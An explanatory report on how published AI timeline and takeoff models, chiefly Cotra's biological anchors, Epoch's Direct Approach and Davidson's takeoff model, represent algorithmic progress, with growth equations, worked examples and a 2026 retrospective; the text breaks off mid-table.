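# How published AI timeline and takeoff models treat algorithmic progress

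## The quantities and the growth equation behind the forecasts

AI timeline models make quantitative forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, often the point where it can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Takeoff models estimate how fast AI will improve as it approaches and passes that level. Most of these models treat computation as the main input, so that systems trained with more computation are more capable. But the same amount of computation produces more capable systems over time, because researchers keep finding better training methods, model designs and data. This is usually called algorithmic progress. "Software progress" is probably the better term, since much of the gain may come from better data, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

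### Software efficiency and effective compute

The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic on a chip. A forecaster can estimate how many FLOP it would take to train human-level AI with the algorithms of some base year, and then estimate when training runs will reach that size. A forecast that leaves out software progress gives too late a date, because better algorithms reduce the FLOP required while budgets grow and chips improve. The *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson, 2023) gives an example in which, with 2020 algorithms, some weaker AI would take 10^30 FLOP to train and human-level AI would take 10^36. Spending on training runs grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and software efficiency at 40%. These rates add up to 110%, which closes the millionfold gap in a little under 13 years. Without the software term, it takes almost 20.

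Software efficiency, or S, is the number of units of computation needed in a base year to do what one unit does today. If a lab needed 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain test score in 2020, the base year, and a lab in 2023 needs a quarter of that, S has risen from 1 to 4. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by S. If the 2023 lab uses 10^25 FLOP, its effective compute is 4 × 10^25, which is forty times that of the 2020 run, with a factor of ten from chips and money and a factor of four from software.

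Unlike a better chip, which helps only those who buy it, a better algorithm raises the output of every chip already in place. This advantage matters for fast takeoffs, and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the economy, includes it in its equations.

A single number for S leaves out important differences. The same improvement may save more computation in large training runs than in small ones. It may also reduce the computation needed to train a model but not the computation needed to run it. In a forecast, training savings determine when somebody can train a given system, while savings in running it determine how many copies they can run. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is also hard to fit into the definition. As Ho notes, it reduces the computation needed to reach a known level of ability, but it does not let a lab go beyond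 that level with the same computation.

### Converting between units

Modellers state the pace of software progress in four ways. If T is the halving time in years, meaning the time in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance falls by half, then:

- continuous growth rate = ln 2 / T, or about 0.693 / T
- yearly factor = 2^(1/T)
- orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten) per year = log10(2) / T, or about 0.301 / T

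Davidson takes a 16-month halving time from OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency*, a study of image recognition. This gives T = 1.33 years, which is equivalent to continuous growth of 52% a year, a factor of 1.7 a year, or 0.23 OOMs a year.

| Halving time | Continuous growth rate | Yearly factor | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 28% | 1.3 | 0.12 |
| 16 months | 52% | 1.7 | 0.23 |
| 12 months | 69% | 2 | 0.30 |
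| 9 months | 92% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 7.6 months | 110% | 3 | 0.48 |
| 3.6 months | 230% | 10 | 1.00 |

A continuous growth rate is easy to misread as a yearly increase. Growth at a continuous 52% compounds to an increase of 68% over the year. Davidson uses continuous rates because they can be added when effective compute is a product of several factors, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs.

The range in the table is still disputed. The studies behind *GATE* put the halving time at 9 to 16 months, but Ho's best guess in February 2026 was a factor of about ten a year, with an 80% interval from two to fifty.

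### A trend in time or a law of research

The simplest way to include software in a forecast is to assume that S doubles every T years, whatever else happens. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report does this. The approach needs no data on researchers or their budgets, but it rules out any feedback, because software would improve at the same pace even if the field doubled in size or AI took over the research.

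The alternative makes progress depend on research. The usual equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies. For software it reads:

growth rate of S = theta × S^(−beta) × I^lambda

I is the current research input, which a modeller may count in researchers, in dollars or in some mixture of labour and computation.

Lambda, the input elasticity, is the percentage rise in the pace of progress from a one percent rise in research input. If lambda is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. The same doubling makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast if lambda is 0.4, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

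Beta, the difficulty exponent, measures how strongly progress slows as S rises and the easier improvements run out. If beta is 0.8 and S has grown to ten times its starting value, the same research effort produces about a sixth of the original growth rate.

Theta is a constant that sets the overall speed of progress. It affects the forecasted dates but not whether progress speeds up or slows down.

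Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth law. Research drives growth, but if beta is above zero, steady growth requires an ever larger research effort. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady 35% a year for decades, while the research effort behind that growth rose eighteenfold, which Jones converts into a beta of about 0.2. For the American economy as a whole, beta is about 3 if lambda is 1, so beta evidently varies widely between fields.

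Suppose now that research input grows at a constant rate. S can grow at a constant rate too only if the right-hand side of the law stays constant, which means that beta times the growth rate of S must equal lambda times the growth rate of I. In the long run, therefore:

growth rate of S = (lambda / beta) × growth rate of I

The ratio lambda / beta is r, the returns to software research. If r is 2 and research effort grows at 20% a year, software efficiency grows at 40% a year.

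This result makes the two approaches hard to tell apart on past data, because a field whose inputs have grown exponentially will show a steady exponential trend in S even if the law is true. The fixed trend is also a special case of the law, with beta and lambda both at zero, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production*. They tried to separate the two statistically and found that often no measure of research input fits the data significantly better than leaving research out. The case for the law is largely theoretical, because it seems implausible that software would improve just as fast with nobody working on it. The two approaches give different forecasts when research input departs from its past trend, as it should if AI starts to do the research.

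The estimate of r also depends on how inputs are measured. Because r is a ratio of growth rates, using a narrow measure that grows twice as fast as a broad one halves r. Erdil and colleagues give the example of computer chess, where the relevant input could be the people working on the leading chess programs or everyone working on game-playing software. They see no general way to choose between such measures.

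#### What a doubling of research buys

When lambda is 1, the law takes a form that is easier to think with. Multiply both sides by S to get the absolute increase:

dS/dt = theta × S^(1 − beta) × I

Bring all the terms in S to the left:

S^(beta − 1) dS = theta × I dt

Now integrate. The right side becomes theta times K, where K is cumulative research input, all the research ever done. The left side becomes S^beta / beta. If K counts research from the start of the field, when S was negligible, the constant of integration drops out:

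S = (beta × theta × K)^(1/beta)

Each doubling of cumulative research input K gives 1/beta doublings of software efficiency S, and 1/beta equals r when lambda is 1. With beta at 0.8, r is 1.25, so doubling K multiplies S by 2^1.25, or about 2.4. If lambda is below 1, the same derivation works, but K must be the sum of I^lambda over time instead of the sum of I.

The original sources use these letters differently. Jones sometimes writes the law for the absolute increase in S, which is proportional to S^phi, so phi = 1 − beta. Davidson follows that convention and defines r as 1/(1 − phi). This definition leaves out lambda, so the condition for acceleration, derived below, becomes r × lambda > 1 instead of r > 1. *GATE* uses phi for what this report calls beta, so a phi of 0.8 in *GATE* is a phi of 0.2 in Jones's notation.

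### When AI does the research

Suppose AI systems do all the software research, on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, so research input rises in proportion to S. Write I = c × S, where c stands for the stock of chips, and put this into the law:

growth rate of S = theta × c^lambda × S^(lambda − beta)

Doubling S from any starting value multiplies its growth rate by 2^(lambda − beta). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(beta − lambda) times as long as the one before.

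How S grows depends on whether lambda is larger than beta, that is, whether r exceeds 1. If it does, each doubling of S takes less time than the last, and the doubling times add up to a finite total. Taken literally, the equation then makes S infinite at a definite date. Davidson calls this case a software singularity. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, which Davidson calls a fizzle. If r is exactly 1, S grows exponentially.

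Davidson gives the intuition for the case where lambda is 1. A thousand AI researchers take a year to double the cumulative input to software. The next doubling needs twice as much work. But if r is above 1, software efficiency has more than doubled in the meantime, so the same chips now run more than two thousand researchers, who complete the second doubling in under a year.

The same value of r above 1 can produce sharper or milder acceleration, depending on lambda and beta. For example, r is 1.25 both when lambda = 1 and beta = 0.8 and when lambda = 0.4 and beta = 0.32. Each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the one before in the first case, and 2^(−0.08), or about 0.95, times as long in the second. If the first doubling takes a year, the first ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) take 5.8 years in the first case and 7.9 in the second. The next ten take 1.4 and 4.5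 years, respectively. For each doubling to take half as long as the last, lambda would have to exceed beta by 1. With lambda at 1, beta would then have to be 0, which means that software never gets harder to improve.

This is a problem for forecasters because past data mostly let them estimate only the ratio, r. They must get lambda from somewhere else, and their choice can shift the later stages of a takeoff by years. A lambda fitted to the growth of a human research field also may not hold for a sudden jump to millions of virtual researchers. In a July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing such work and recombining it could cap progress even after full automation.

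The condition r > 1 rests on other assumptions too. Perhaps the most important, identified in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, is that thinking is the only input. Software research also needs experiments, which require chips. If better software does little to reduce the computation that experiments use, the equation overstates the case for runaway growth. The condition also depends on which efficiency S measures. The feedback depends on how many AI researchers a stock of chips can support, and therefore on the computation needed to run models, but many of the available measurements concern the computation needed to train them.

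The assumption of a fixed stock of chips errs the other way. In practice the stock grows, and then software can keep growing even when r is below 1. Setting the growth rate in the equation above to a constant gives, for that case:

growth rate of S = r / (1 − r) × growth rate of c

If r were 0.8, the growth rate of software efficiency would settle at four times that of the chips. Progress would still be very fast, but it would fade if the supply of new chips stopped.

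### The ceiling

No real quantity becomes infinite, so most models put a ceiling on software efficiency. Having a ceiling has some theoretical basis. *GATE* points out that many standard algorithms already run as fast as mathematics permits. AI training probably has a limit too, but where it lies is mostly guesswork.

A model can impose the ceiling abruptly, by letting the trend run until S reaches the maximum and then stopping it. Davidson instead lets r fall towards zero as the limit approaches. GATE multiplies the growth rate by a further term:

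(log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S_0)

Here S_0 is the starting value and S_max is the ceiling. The term is the fraction of the orders of magnitude between them that software has yet to gain, so it starts at 1 and falls to 0 as software approaches the ceiling. If the ceiling is six orders of magnitude above S_0, growth is half its unconstrained rate after a gain of three orders of magnitude and a sixth of that rate after five.

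A gradual ceiling like this can affect growth long before S gets near it. In a model that combines GATE's term with fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips, the growth rate rises only while the natural logarithm of S_max / S is greater than 1 / (lambda − beta). With lambda = 1 and beta = 0.8, progress accelerates until S is about 2.2 OOMs below the ceiling. With lambda = 0.4 and beta = 0.32, it stops accelerating 5.4 OOMs below the ceiling. If the ceiling is only five OOMs above the starting point, progress never accelerates with the second pair of values, even though r is 1.25.

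## Biological anchors in 2020, with fixed halving times and ceilings

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known early forecast to treat software progress as a fixed trend over time. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when an AI project could afford the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning a model whose effects would be at least as profound as those of the Industrial Revolution.

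The method starts with the computation that training would take using the algorithms of 2020. Nobody could measure this, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. For the anchors that carry most of the weight, the formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^alpha

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in a second. Cotra's central estimate is 10^16 FLOP, ten times the figure for the human brain. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network, and K and alpha are constants that relate the amount of training data to P. H is the effective horizon, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. H could plausibly range from one subjective second to several years, so Cotra splits this family into short-, medium- and long-horizon anchors.

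Three more anchors use other biological quantities: the computation a brain performs while growing to adulthood, the computation of all nervous systems over evolution, and the size of the human genome. Cotra gives the six anchors a combined weight of 90% and leaves 10% for the possibility that they are all too low.

The date then depends on trends in chip prices, budgets and software. With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the required computation has about a 46% chance of becoming affordable by 2050, and she chose 2050 as her median.

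### The AlexNet measurement

The software trend comes mainly from OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency*, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much training computation six leading open-source image-recognition models, published between 2012 and 2019, needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012, on a standard set of labelled photographs. The 2019 model, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had. A curve through the six points gives a halving time of about 16 months.

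Cotra had two other pieces of evidence. One was that commercial programs for solving mixed integer optimisation problems halved their running time on fixed hardware about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. The other was a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of six areas of computing, mostly outside machine learning. Cotra relied on a colleague's reading of the survey, which put the halving time at 13 to 36 months.

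The AlexNet figure depends on the target accuracy. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) reproduces a result by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in which the halving time for image recognition varies tenfold depending on the accuracy chosen. AlexNet's accuracy was a low target by 2019 standards.

### Why Cotra assumed slower progress

Cotra thought that all of these measurements would overstate progress towards a transformative model. They cover narrow problems with clear scores, which large groups of researchers can work on directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers could not work directly on reducing the computation needed to train one. Any reduction would have to carry over from work on other things, such as image classifiers and language models. A transformative model might also need several partly separate abilities, such as vision, language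 and movement, and halving its training computation could require progress on each of them.

Cotra therefore lengthened the halving times to between 2 and 3.5 years. This reduces yearly progress, measured in orders of magnitude, to between 38% and 67% of the rate implied by the 16-month trend, or roughly half. She did not calculate the size of the adjustment. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust, and that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Davidson's takeoff model later used the same adjustment.

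The halving times and ceilings differ by anchor because an anchor with a low training requirement implies that algorithms are already good and have less room to improve. The last column below, which is not Cotra's, gives the year in which each trend would reach its ceiling if it ran at full speed from 2020.

| Anchor | Weight | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Halving time | Ceiling | Ceiling reached |
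|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs | 2043 |
| Short horizon | 15% | 10^31 | 3 years | 2 OOMs | 2040 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 3 OOMs | 2050 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 3 OOMs | 2040 |
| Long horizon | 20% | 10^38 | 2 years | 4 OOMs | 2047 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | 5 OOMs | 2053 |

The ceilings are approximate, but they matter more than their place in the model might suggest, because all of them take effect within about a decade of the forecast's median date. For the short-horizon anchor, Cotra's median falls by only 1.5 orders of magnitude by 2100, from 10^31 FLOP to 3 × 10^29.

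### The medium-horizon anchor from 2020 to 2050

The medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, starts with a requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP. The requirement halves every two years until 2040, when it reaches the ceiling of a 1,000-fold reduction, at 3 × 10^31 FLOP. Without the ceiling, thirty years of progress would bring 15 halvings and reduce the requirement by a factor of about 33,000, to 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

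Turning this into a date also requires trends in spending and the price of computation. Cotra assumed a $1 billion training run in 2025, at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. After that, she assumed that spending doubles every two years and the price of computation halves every two and a half, so affordable computation grows by 0.27 OOMs a year. She capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. With American GDP at about $21 trillion in 2020 and growing by 3% a year, spending reaches that cap around 2042, and affordable computation then grows by 0.13 OOMs a year.

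The table shows when a project could first afford the median requirement for this anchor, under different software assumptions.

| Software progress | With the 3-OOM ceiling | Without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2066 | 2066 |
| Halving every 2 years (Cotra) | 2044 | 2042 |
| Halving every 16 months (AlexNet) | 2044 | 2039 |
| Halving every 7.6 months (threefold a year) | 2044 | 2032 |

Without a ceiling, using the AlexNet rate unadjusted brings the date forward by about three years, and a threefold yearly gain brings it forward by almost ten. With the ceiling, a faster rate leaves the date at 2044 unless the ceiling rises too. Even at Cotra's rate, software gains its full three orders of magnitude by 2040, and the project then has to wait for money and chips.

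The long-horizon anchor behaves the same way, but its ceiling causes a longer delay. A project could afford the median requirement in about 2063 with the ceiling and 2054 without it. For these two anchors, which together have half the weight, the most important judgement about software is how much room for improvement remains. Cotra had even less evidence for that than for the rate of improvement.

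### Forecasters' views of the same input

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts forecast catastrophic risks. One question was how far training efficiency on image recognition would have improved over AlexNet by 2024 and 2030. Hadshar inferred a halving time of 1.6 years from the superforecasters' median answers in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. This was the one input on which the superforecasters expected faster progress than Cotra. They expected much slower changes than Cotra in spending and hardware prices, with spending on the largest training run doubling every 8.4 years and the price of computation halving every 4.1 years.

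With all of these inputs in Cotra's model, the probability of affordable TAI by 2050 falls from about 46% to about 20%, and the median moves from 2050 to roughly 2090. Most of that change comes from spending and chip prices. Hadshar does not report the effect of the software input alone, but the output hardly changed when she lengthened the halving time by a factor of 1.7, to 2.72 years. She tried this because the tournament question concerned a narrow task, and 1.7 was her estimate of Cotra's own adjustment.

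The ceilings probably explain much of the software rate's small effect. Starting from 2020, software improves by three orders of magnitude by 2036 if the halving time is 1.6 years, and by 2047 if it is 2.72 years. If the median date is around 2090, the difference between the two disappears long before then. The tournament therefore mostly shows that the rate has little effect in a model with low ceilings and slow growth in spending, and it is weak evidence that the rate is unimportant in general.

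### Epoch's Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecast that also takes software progress as an external input. Its Direct Approach estimates the computation required from scaling laws instead of the brain. These are fitted curves that relate a language model's prediction error to its size and training data. Epoch extrapolates such a curve to the point where a human judge could hardly tell the model's output from an expert's over the length of a scientific paper. This gives a soft upper limit on the computation required, which Epoch then adjusts downwards.

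The software term has three parts: a base rate, a multiplier for the difference between image recognition and transformative AI, and a limit. A simulation draws a value for each part and calculates the software gain A in year t:

A = L × (1 − exp(−V / L)), where V = 10^((t − 2022) × m × g)

Here g is the base rate in orders of magnitude per year, m is the multiplier, V is the gain without any limit, and L is the limit. Growth stays close to its full rate until software is about one order of magnitude below the limit, then slows.

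The base rate comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image recognition. The main text gives 0.4 OOMs a year, with an 80% interval from 0.244 to 0.775. The technical appendix still has a central value of 0.55, and its spread matches an earlier poll of Epoch's staff, which the study was supposed to replace. The other two parts, the multiplier and the limit, also come from internal polls. The multiplier in the appendix has a median of about 0.66, so Epoch's staff agreed with Cotra that progress would be slower towards transformative AI than in image recognition, but made a smaller adjustment. With a base rate of 0.4, this multiplier gives a halving time of about 14 months. The median limit is 5.2 OOMs, with an 80% interval from roughly 2 to 12.

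The model's median date is 2029, with 57% of the probability before 2030 and 10% after 2084. Software only partly explains the earlier date, because Epoch also assumes much faster growth in spending and a different training requirement. But the rate of algorithmic progress has more influence here than in Cotra's model, because a typical simulation does not approach its limit until the late 2030s or the 2040s. In *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, which repeats the tournament exercise with Epoch's model, growth in spending makes the largest difference to the output, followed closely by the base rate of algorithmic progress.

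### The 2026 retrospective

By 2026, a median of 2050 looked too late to most people who follow the subject. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from that year, treats the assumption about algorithmic progress as the main error. It relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra and Davidson with Epoch's later measurements. Cotra and Davidson assumed that software would improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch's figure was 200%, which means tripling each year. Their assumptions about spending and chip prices were fairly close.

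Effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, against an expected 3.6. The forecasts were therefore too low by a factor of about three each year, the product of about 2.3 for software and 1.3 for physical computation. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall. Astral Codex Ten concludes that correcting the software parameter alone would have brought the forecast "very close" to current expectations.

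This seems right about the rate but incomplete. In the calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, a threefold yearly gain moves the date from 2042 to 2032 only if the ceiling is also removed. Correcting the rate in 2020 but keeping Cotra's ceilings would still have put that anchor in the 2040s.

The attribution also assumes that the brain-based training requirement is correct, although Hadshar notes that the model is very sensitive to it. With Cotra's own trends for software, prices and spending, lowering the medium-horizon anchor's requirement from 3 × 10^34 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP would give a date of 2030. Unlike the growth rates, the requirement cannot be checked against data, at least until somebody trains a transformative model, so an error in it could be just as large.

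Astral Codex Ten argues that the rate was so far off because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains, while plenty remained to be found at the frontier. Cotra had reasoned the opposite, that progress would be slower towards a harder and less defined goal. For language models, later data favour Astral Codex Ten's view. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimate a halving time of about 8 months, which shows that AlexNet was a poor guide to language models. However, predicting text is also a well-defined task that researchers optimise directly, so these measurements do not settle whether progress towards a transformative model is slower than progress on benchmarks.

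The way Cotra modelled software progress made the error worse. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out that the model uses a single fixed halving time where it should use a distribution. Most of the uncertainty in the output therefore comes from the training requirement, and the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the present median.

Cotra shortened her median to 2040 in August 2022, in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten notes that she listed about five changes that brought the date forward, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. She had identified the software estimate as a weak point in 2020, but she mostly revised other parts of the argument.

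### Paradigm changes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected to the idea of a smooth software trend. He thought the advance that produces transformative AI might be a new paradigm that no multiplier on computation can represent. Building a working aeroplane was routine by 1920, but in 1900 nobody could have done it by spending more on existing methods. He also expected people to search hard for a new paradigm, so he thought that if existing methods would only succeed in the 2050s, something else would probably succeed first.

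Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerns assumptions the report does not make. Cotra estimated when one route to transformative AI (TAI) would become affordable, rather than when TAI will arrive. She accepted part of the objection and thought the model probably understates the chance of TAI at later dates, because by then the field would have found routes that do not depend on scaling up the algorithms of 2020.

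Astral Codex Ten adds that, six years on, no new paradigm had replaced deep learning and the scaling laws had mostly held. The closest thing to a break came around 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering, and the length of tasks that AI could complete started to grow faster. The retrospective considers this too small to be the change Yudkowsky had in mind, but says he was right in his general conclusion that the date would come earlier than Cotra's.

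The record supports a smooth trend over those six years, but Cotra's definition of software efficiency covers only the computation used in training. The trend is smooth partly because this measure excludes gains from letting models compute for longer when they are used.

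## Davidson's takeoff model in 2023, where research inputs drive software

Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, kept Cotra's approach to training requirements but replaced her calendar trend with the growth law, so that software efficiency depends on how much research people and AI systems have done. The forecast can then include the speed-up from AI doing part of the research. Epoch AI programmed the resulting Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where visitors can change the model's inputs.

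The model's two main outputs are the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the length of takeoff. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks people do, and takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of those tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson weights tasks by what people earned doing them in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year.

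As in Cotra's model, AI capabilities depend on the effective compute of the largest training run. Investment in chips and research grows faster after companies and governments "wake up" to the economic value of advanced AI.

### Deriving the returns to software research

Under the growth law, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Davidson uses the AlexNet rate of 52% a year for software efficiency. He takes the rate for research input from Tamay Besiroglu's dissertation, which estimates that inflation-adjusted spending on computer vision research grew by about 20% a year between 2012 and 2020. Dividing 52 by 20 gives 2.6, which Davidson rounds to 2.5, so each doubling of cumulative research would double software efficiency two and a half times.

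Davidson halves this to 1.25, following Cotra's adjustment for the difference between image recognition and a system nobody has built yet. The *Takeoff speeds report* adds a second reason for halving, that researchers tend to measure progress in the areas where it is fastest. It also gives an argument against halving. Some algorithmic improvements save more computation in large training runs than in small ones, so the computation required for AGI may be falling faster than that required for image recognition. Davidson does not try to weigh these arguments against each other. He keeps the halving for consistency with Cotra and gives r a wide range in the simulations, from 0.8 to 5.

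The input data are weak, as Davidson admits. Besiroglu counted paper authors in three subfields and multiplied the counts by the average scientific salary in each country. After Davidson's correction for inflation, the results grow by 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in research on graphs. Davidson thinks these rates are probably too high. The number of authors may not track the number of full-time researchers, and the salary adjustment does not account for most newcomers to a growing field being young. The law also depends on cumulative research, which grows more slowly than annual research when a field has recently sped up.

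Davidson expects spending on software research to grow by 25% a year after the wake-up. Multiplying that rate by 1.25 gives software growth of 31% a year, close to the 28% in Cotra's model. So the new law changes the forecast very little as long as people do the research.

This agreement also hides errors in the input data. Suppose research effort had grown by 40% a year instead of 20%, and continued to do so. The estimate of r would halve, but the forecast of software growth would stay the same because the lower r multiplies a higher growth rate. Once AI does the research, r alone determines whether progress accelerates, so the error no longer cancels.

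### From research effort to software efficiency

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research, and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute. In every time step, the model determines which software research tasks AI can do, combines human and AI work into one research input, adds this to the research already done, and calculates a new level of software efficiency.

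In Davidson's model, AI takes over a task once both somebody has trained a system with enough effective compute to do it and there is enough computation to run enough copies to replace the people doing it. The second condition rarely matters for software, because the field employs few people. The model starts with 1.6 million software researchers in 2022, which Davidson says is 10 to 100 times too many, but this hardly affects the results. After the wake-up, the share of the world's computation that runs AI software researchers rises rapidly to about 10%.

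In the simplest version of the model, research input is:

I = L^(1 − f) × C^f

L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of tasks that AI does. People do everything when f is 0, and research input is proportional to effective compute when f is 1. For values in between, AI contributes f times the growth rate of C to the growth of research input. If effective compute doubles or triples every year, this contribution exceeds the planned 25% growth in human effort once AI does roughly a quarter of the tasks.

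This formula is too optimistic about partial automation, because it lets a huge amount of AI work on some tasks make up for a shortage of human work on the rest. The full model therefore limits substitution between tasks. If people divide their time evenly over the tasks that AI cannot do, the standard form of such a function is:

I = [(1 − f)^(1 − rho) × L^rho + f^(1 − rho) × C^rho]^(1 / rho)

Rho determines how easily one task can substitute for another, and the elasticity of substitution is 1 / (1 − rho). Davidson's preferred value is −0.5, which gives an elasticity of two thirds. With rho below zero, research input has a maximum for any given number of people, however many AI researchers there are. At −0.5, the maximum is L / (1 − f)^3:

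| Share of research tasks done by AI | Largest possible increase in research input |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2 times |
| 50% | 8 times |
| 80% | 125 times |
| 95% | 8,000 times |

With half the tasks automated and 10,000 times as much AI labour as human labour, research input grows by a factor of at least 100 under the simple formula, but just under 8 under the formula with limited substitution. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from automating the last tasks, and when it happens depends heavily on how much more effective compute those tasks need.

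Software research also needs physical computation for experiments, which the *Takeoff speeds report* treats inconsistently. In the main text, physical computation performs a constant share of software tasks, but according to a footnote, the simulation omits bottlenecks from experiments. An appendix on the equations includes physical capital only in hardware research.

Davidson's best guess for lambda, which sets the penalty for parallel work, is about two thirds, so ten times as many researchers make progress 4.6 times as fast. Because past data determine only the ratio of lambda to beta, the choice of lambda does not change the condition for acceleration. But a lower lambda lengthens the delay between faster growth in research spending and the faster software growth that results.

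Finally, the model converts total research into software efficiency using r, which falls by the same amount with each order of magnitude of efficiency gained and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 2 and the ceiling is six orders of magnitude away, r will be 1 after a gain of three orders of magnitude.

This makes the choice between starting values of 1.25 and 2.5 for r more important than it looks. If r starts at 1.25, it drops below 1 after software has covered a fifth of the distance to the ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), compared with three fifths if it starts at 2.5. Software growing at 31% a year gains about 2.7 OOMs between 2020 and 2040. If the ceiling is less than 13 OOMs above the 2020 level, an r that starts at 1.25 would therefore fall below 1 before 2040, and software could no longer keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

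Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. It also makes the largest training run more effective, so AI can do more of the research tasks.

### The effective FLOP gap

The effective FLOP gap is the increase in effective compute between a training run that produces AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks and one that produces AI able to do all of them. In Davidson's central case, AGI takes 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is ten times Cotra's median for transformative AI, because Davidson thinks AGI is harder to build than transformative AI. The gap is four orders of magnitude, so AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP.

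The evidence for the size of the gap is indirect and mixed. The largest training run when Davidson wrote used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so if AGI requires 10^36 FLOP, the gap can be at most about 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs). When language model scores on a set of benchmarks are extrapolated, the first and last benchmarks to reach 90% are four to five OOMs apart. Davidson reduces this to about three to allow for better scaling methods, then adds two because jobs vary more than benchmarks do.

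Comparisons with brains suggest a smaller gap. In studies of human brain volume, a brain 10% larger is associated with roughly 4.5 more IQ points. If AI models scaled in the same way, 100 times more training computation would raise IQ from 45 to 155. Davidson also expects firms to find it awkward to automate only part of a job, which could delay the automation of many jobs until AI can do nearly everything. Overall, he guesses that the gap is about four orders of magnitude, though he wouldn't be surprised by one or eight. He uses a smaller gap if AGI needs little computation and a larger one if it needs a lot.

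The code calculates every other threshold from the gap and the AGI requirement. In the central case, it gives:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Training requirement with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4 × 10^30 FLOP |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10^31 FLOP |
| 20% | 10^32 FLOP |
| 50% | 5 × 10^33 FLOP |
| 100% | 10^36 FLOP |

### The first doubling after full automation

Davidson roughly calculates how fast software would improve once AI can do all the research. He assumes that 20,000 good researchers now double software efficiency every two years, which takes 40,000 researcher-years. The easier improvements will have been made by the time AGI arrives, so the next doubling will take more research. If cumulative research has grown a hundredfold by then, which takes 20 years at 23% a year, that doubling will need about 4 million researcher-years.

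The number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on the size of its training run. A training run of 10^32 effective FLOP over four months would require about 10^25 FLOP per second. If the lab then used a tenth of this capacity for software research, it would have 10^24 FLOP per second. If an AI researcher needs 10^16 FLOP per second to match a person, that is enough for 100 million of them. They would complete 4 million researcher-years of work in 0.04 years, or about two weeks. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a figure of about a month.

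The number of AI researchers also depends on training requirements. If AGI took 10^36 FLOP to train but no more compute to run, the same tenth of capacity would support 10,000 times as many.

The division assumes that AI researchers never get in each other's way. If lambda is instead two thirds, and human research grows at 23% a year until then, the same 100 million AIs would take a little over three months to double the research total. But Davidson also guesses that an AGI would be about 60 times as productive as a human researcher, multiplying ten for faster thinking, three for working without sleep or leisure, and two for motivation. That would more than offset the penalty from lambda, though at such speeds waiting for experiments could become the main limit.

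### Would software keep accelerating?

The first doubling could be very fast even if the second took longer. Davidson estimates r from several sources to judge whether the doublings would speed up on a fixed stock of chips, then reduces each estimate to account for conditions around the arrival of AGI.

| Evidence | r from the data | r after Davidson's reductions |
|---|---|---|
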